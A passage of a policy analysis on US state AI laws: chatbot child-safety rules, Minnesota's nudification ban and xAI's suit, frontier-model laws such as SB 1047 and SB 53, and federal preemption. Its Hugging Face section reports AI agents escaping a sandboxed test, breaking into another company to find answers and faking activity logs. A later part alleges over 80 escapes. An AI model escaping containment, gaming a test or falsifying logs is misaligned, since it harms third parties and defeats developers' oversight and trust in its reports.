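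There is little evidence yet on whether SB 243 works. From July 2027, companies must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. That figure will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean more distressed users or better detection, and it will not show whether anyone called the hotline.

Newsom had promised to develop a new children's AI bill in 2026 (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). SB 300, one attempt to amend SB 243's main safeguards, passed the Senate in January 2026, cleared an Assembly committee 12–1 on 1 July and went to the Appropriations Committee (LegiScan, *CA SB300*).

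### Colorado's chatbot Act

Colorado went further than SB 243 without adopting AB 1064's standard. Governor Jared Polis signed HB 26-1263 on 29 May 2026, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) covers AI systems open to the public that primarily simulate human conversation, which could include general-purpose chatbots as well as companions.

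| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 243 | Colorado's Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a user's age | Actual knowledge until 2027, then a reasonable determination | No duty to find out | Must estimate age by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods |
| Suicide and self-harm | Chatbot must not be foreseeably capable of encouraging it in a child | Protocol and crisis referral | Protocol and crisis referral |
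| Sexual content for minors | Chatbot must not be foreseeably capable of it | Reasonable measures against explicit images and direct urging | Technically feasible measures against explicit content |
| Emotional dependence in minors | Limits on flattery and on maximising engagement | Break reminders | Technically feasible measures against simulated dependence, and no rewards for using the service more |

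The phrase "technically feasible measures" addresses the objection that defeated AB 1064. A company must try to stop its chatbot from, for example, begging a lonely teenager not to log off, but one bad reply does not automatically put the company in breach. The weakness is that a company can dispute what is feasible, and it knows more about its model than the state does.

The Act also bars companies from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers. Parents get tools to manage a child's account. Annual reports begin in July 2027, and the state must publish them, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). The attorney general's draft rules for the automated-decision law also cover this Act.

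### Age checks after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

Colorado's Act depends on companies estimating users' ages, and the closest Supreme Court case is about pornography. In 2023 Texas required websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The adult industry's trade association sued, arguing that the checks burdened adults' right to see lawful material.

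The Court upheld Texas's age-verification requirement by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and may require proof of age to do so. The Court therefore considered the burden on adults incidental and applied *intermediate scrutiny*, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive method would work as well. An appeals court had earlier struck down the health warnings that the same law required.

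*Paxton* strongly supports rules that keep sexually explicit chatbot content from minors. It gives much less support to rules on flattery or emotional dependence, because minors have a right to most other speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, holding that a state cannot create a new category of speech that is forbidden only to them. A company challenging Colorado's Act would cite *Brown*. The state could answer that it regulates how a product behaves towards a child. Courts have not settled how far a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. AB 1064 would have raised the same problem more severely.

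### Minnesota's nudification ban

Nudification tools take a photograph of a clothed person and generate a realistic nude. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts the testimony of three women at a legislative hearing in February 2026, who described how a man they knew and trusted had used one on their pictures. One of the women, Jessica Guistolise, said he had made such images of more than 80 other women. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt while helping to find and notify the others.

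Legislators also heard an estimate that Grok's image-editing tool on X had produced about 3 million sexualised images in its first 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The figure overstates the number of fake nudes because it includes images of people in underwear and swimwear, but even a small fraction of it would mean many victims.

Only one legislator in either house voted against the ban, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May. From 1 August it prohibited anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" a picture, which means adding a realistic intimate part, not shown in the original, to an image of an identifiable person. Penalties run up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue.

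Minnesota's nudification ban is stricter than federal law because it applies before an image exists. Since 2025, federal law has made it a crime to publish such images without consent, and it requires platforms to remove them on request. Minnesota's ban also imposes *strict liability*, as Constantin (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, so a company can be liable even if it did not know about the image and had tried to prevent it.

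### xAI v. Ellison

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. It called the law an overbroad restriction on speech and on the tools of visual expression, while accepting that the state probably had a compelling interest in stopping fake nudes of people who had not consented. The company said its own policies already forbade such images, and it has sued users who got around its filters.

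xAI's best argument concerns the definition of an intimate part. Minnesota borrowed it from its sexual assault law, where it describes unwanted touching and includes the inner thigh and the breast "of a human being". TechSpot reports the company's complaint that the ban could therefore cover pictures of shirtless men and harmless swimwear. The definition of "nudify" does not mention consent either, so it seems to cover a model who alters her own photograph. xAI also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion. That is simple multiplication by the maximum penalty, and no court would have to impose it.

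The state replied that xAI was asking the judge to strike down the whole law in advance. To win such a case, a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones, and a few swimwear pictures would not outweigh millions of fake nudes. Minnesota could answer much of the objection by narrowing the definition and adding an exception for consent.

The Justice Department backed xAI's lawsuit in a filing on 18 August but took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law. It argued that the ban went further than federal law and, according to Gizmodo, that differing state rules could hold back the AI industry. Some free-speech groups with no stake in xAI, including the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, also thought that parts of the wording went too far (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*).

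Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on 31 July, the day before the ban took effect, and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. Courts in that region weigh the challenger's chance of winning, the threat of *irreparable harm* (harm that a later award of damages cannot repair), the harm to others, and the public interest. Frank relied on the last three. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and he wrote that if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm" it would have acted sooner. By contrast, challengers to Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect on the same day, had filed their three lawsuits by 3 June.

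Frank found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state. He did not decide whether xAI was likely to win and left the First Amendment question for later, so the ruling gives almost no guidance on whether a state may ban these tools.

xAI appealed the same day. Frank also declined to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, then granted the suspension on 2 October. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

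The order is surprising because the same court refused in February to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). The state had cited that case to argue that even free-speech plaintiffs must prove irreparable harm. The judges may have thought xAI's constitutional claim was strong or the penalties unusually threatening, but they gave no reasons.

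The ban may be on hold only for xAI, although news reports describe it as on hold for everyone. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal courts that block a law have generally had to limit the order to the parties who sued.

The ban was in force for two months, too short to measure its effect on the number of fake nudes. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users, and eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* describes a national product starting to differ by state. Bans are harder to enforce against small specialist sites, because many hide their owners or operate from abroad. Sixteen of these sites drew 200 million visits in the first half of 2024.

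### Why Minnesota's ban got further

Legislators overwhelmingly supported both bills, but Walz signed one and Newsom vetoed the other. Walz had an easier decision because few people would defend a tool for undressing strangers. Millions of teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, and Newsom worried that AB 1064's definition of a companion was broad enough to affect them.

The evidence of harm also differed. The existence of a fake nude injures the person it depicts, and the women at the hearing could show exactly what had happened to them. The link between a chatbot and a suicide depends on what else was happening in the child's life, and the courts had not yet tested it. Newsom's phrase "a handful of disturbing instances" understates two deaths but fairly describes what people knew at the time.

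Minnesota's rule is at least as absolute as the one in AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed, because a company with good filters is still liable if one user gets around them. It is less burdensome, though, because a company can comply by refusing to edit photographs of real people. Users would then lose some satire and restored family pictures, both of which xAI mentioned in its complaint. A company that could not meet AB 1064's standard would have had to remove the features that make a chatbot a companion or turn away everyone under 18.

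## Frontier AI: safety laws after a veto and under threat of preemption

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws usually define it by the amount of computation used to train it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report the worst incidents but does not prohibit any release. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would override all three.

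### The release ban in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The bill aimed to prevent *critical harms*, such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Critical harms also included death or damage on that scale caused by a model acting largely on its own, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime.

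A developer could not release a covered model, or use it for anything beyond training and reasonable testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause a critical harm or materially help someone else cause one. The developer judged that risk itself and kept records of its tests. No agency had to review a model in advance, so this was not premarket approval, but the attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules.

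Before training a covered model, the developer would also have had to guard it against theft, write a safety plan, and be able to carry out a *full shutdown*. That meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to identify the customer and be able to switch off the machines.

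If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Eight members of Congress from California had written to him that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leaders also opposed it, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom objected mainly that the bill applied to all large models regardless of risk, instead of to high-risk models of every size, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

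SB 53 depends on size even more than SB 1047 did. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The main change was that it demanded less of companies, which suggests that SB 1047's burden mattered more to Newsom than its threshold.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on it for a new bill. In July the bill still required yearly outside audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

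| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Safety plan | Must reflect reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Developer sets the content and must follow it |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
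| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees whose job is to handle the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

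The company decides what to promise on each topic, but these voluntary commitments become legally binding because the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks them. This also gives companies a reason to draft cautiously, since a vague plan is harder to violate. The Act limits this a little by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to their plan within 30 days.

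Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Companies often use their most capable models for months before releasing them, so this rule can cover risks that a rule about releases would miss. The summaries are confidential.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments limited the whistleblower rules to fewer people. An engineer who comes across a problem by chance has to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

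### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with its own ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to drop the ban and replace most of the text with language close to SB 53. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

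Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028, a requirement that California's legislators had removed. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the bill drew nearly unanimous support from both parties.

Illinois's audits fill a gap in California's law. California's attorney general will usually learn that a company has ignored its own framework only if the company admits it, an employee reports it or something goes wrong. But Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company follows its own policies, so a company with a weak plan can pass. SB 1047's auditors would have checked whether a company took reasonable care.

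CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have become law. California's legislature made a similar point in SB 53, writing that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently enough.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills, with some safety filters off, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part.

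An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why a developer might not have to report it. Three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth applies only if all of these conditions are met:

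1. The model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
3. The way it did so demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. The evaluation group METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the first condition much easier to meet. The third condition is still open to dispute because the break-in did little damage. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer has to establish how serious an incident was before it must file a report, although the report is supposed to help the state find that out. New York and Illinois copied the definition word for word.

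Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request and did not require deception, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the event "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm. The release ban would have been less useful because it exempted reasonable testing. The yearly audits and the security duties that began before training would more likely have exposed the weakness.

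There is little public evidence of what SB 53 has achieved. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's yearly summaries of them are due to begin in January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. The outside investigators had access only because the company allowed it, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

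### Whether disclosure is enough

The best defence of SB 53 is that it produces the evidence legislators need for stronger rules. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in the wrong safeguards, while waiting may leave people unprotected. They propose making companies disclose what they know and letting the government check it. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group that proposed this approach and now works at Anthropic, which the law covers. Singer and colleagues concede that California still needs better evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents.

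Critics reply that disclosure helps only people who can avoid the danger, and nobody can opt out of an attack on the power grid. They add that after a disaster, a $1 million fine would mean little and a report would tell the public little it did not already know. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and safeguards against loss of control.

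The evidence argument is sound in principle, but it depends on the law covering near misses, and SB 53 did not cover the clearest one so far. Even someone who opposes a release ban therefore has a reason to widen the definition of an incident. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the Act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new state laws on AI auditing. SB 813 creates a system of state-approved organisations that can verify a model's safety, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

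On 18 November Newsom's administration recommended powers that go beyond SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to ask a court. It could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

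Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the decision falls to his successor and the legislature. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators vote for it to take effect sooner.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Senate rules allow only fiscal measures in such a bill, so supporters there rewrote the clause as a condition on broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, then abandoned the deal and moved to delete the clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July.

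President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states with such laws.

An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot suspend or repeal a state law. Only the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes and agency rules issued under those statutes can override one, so developers still have to obey SB 53. An agency can attach conditions to a grant only where Congress has left it that choice, and courts require the statute to state such conditions clearly. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI. But Congress gave the commission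 power over communications, and claiming authority to regulate AI models would invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

The order works mainly through litigation. ABC News reported in June that the White House had not indicated that it would sue a state over its AI law, but the Justice Department had already joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April. With no federal AI safety statute to enforce, the department must rely mostly on constitutional claims. Its equal protection argument in Colorado would not work against SB 53, which has no similar exemption for diversity. A challenger would more likely argue that the Act compels speech, and the Ninth Circuit's decision on California's training-data law will affect how strong that argument is.

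The order does not seem to have deterred the states. Legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in the first half of 2026 than in the year before.

### The federal bills

Congress can override state AI laws if it regulates the companies rather than the states, as the anticommandeering rule requires. The main proposals differ in how much they would leave to the states.

| Proposal | New federal duties | What states would keep |
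|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | None | Mainly general laws that treat AI like anything else |
| House draft, June 2026 | Published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day | Laws on the use and deployment of AI, plus a role in enforcing the federal rules |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care, and government power to block a release | Unsettled, but the bill would override state AI laws |

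Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the House draft on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. According to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general would still enforce the standards. The fines would be heavier than California's because they could grow daily.

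The line between development and deployment is harder to draw than the draft implies. A rule on testing during training clearly concerns development, but a state ban on releasing a dangerous model arguably concerns deployment, and SB 53 regulates both. But judges would not have to ask why a state passed its law, which they must do under the purpose test for nuclear power.

Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn minimum standards into maximum ones and prevent states from dealing with new dangers. Supporters of a single national rule answer that a developer sells the same model in every state and should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. The federal government also has expertise on weapons and cyberattacks that states lack. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting rules, agree that the federal government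 will often have to lead on national security.

The case for one expert regulator is strong, but the complaint that state laws conflict is a weak argument for this draft. The three frontier laws define an incident the same way and require similar frameworks, and the main difference is Illinois's audits. State laws on chatbots, fake nudes and automated decisions differ much more, but the draft would leave laws on the use of AI in place.

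The Senate draft comes closer to SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. States would give up more under this bill than under the House draft, but in return the federal government would gain the power to block releases, which no state has.

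Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to start again. Control then passes to the Democrats, who won the November elections. Democrats have generally been more protective of state laws, but Trahan and Klobuchar both helped draft bills that would override some of them. The change may therefore affect the terms of preemption more than its chances, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

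### What states could still do under a ceiling

Laws against misleading customers apply to every business, so a federal ceiling on state laws about AI development would probably leave them in place. On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in state court. They allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable to keep people using it and misled consumers about the dangers, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, connects the suits to the states' earlier campaign against social media companies, which led Meta to agree to an $18 billion settlement.

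Some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer can show that the models are aligned with human values. A court order imposing that restriction would control development more directly than SB 53 does. If Congress passed a ceiling, OpenAI would surely argue that it barred such orders, whatever law they were based on.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive and its conduct a *public nuisance*, a legal term for interference with rights shared by a whole community. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

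Nuisance law is a risky basis for the case. States have used it against opioid makers with mixed results, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment, holding that the law did not cover the sale of a product. The deception claim is more conventional. It also shows how disclosure rules can support a lawsuit, because the attorney general can compare a published safety plan with what the company did.

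An investigation can also uncover more than a company discloses voluntarily. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI had made public only 27 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but admitted to the state's investigators that there had been more than 80. Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, so the total depends on how the court counts violations.

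People whom an AI system injures could also sue under product liability law. The *Silkwood* plutonium case is encouraging for them, but the ruling depended on evidence that Congress wanted to preserve such suits, so the wording of any AI bill would matter a great deal.

States can set safety conditions on the AI systems they buy, as any customer can, but they may not use their purchasing as a disguised form of regulation. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was punishing them rather than looking for a good supplier. A state could probably demand an outside audit of a model that its own agencies will use, but it would have a harder time defending a boycott of a developer over a different model.

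New state laws are probably safest from preemption if they address child safety, because the White House has said it will not target such laws. That position would help California's and Colorado's chatbot laws, but those laws do not cover a model that helps build a weapon or breaks out of a test.
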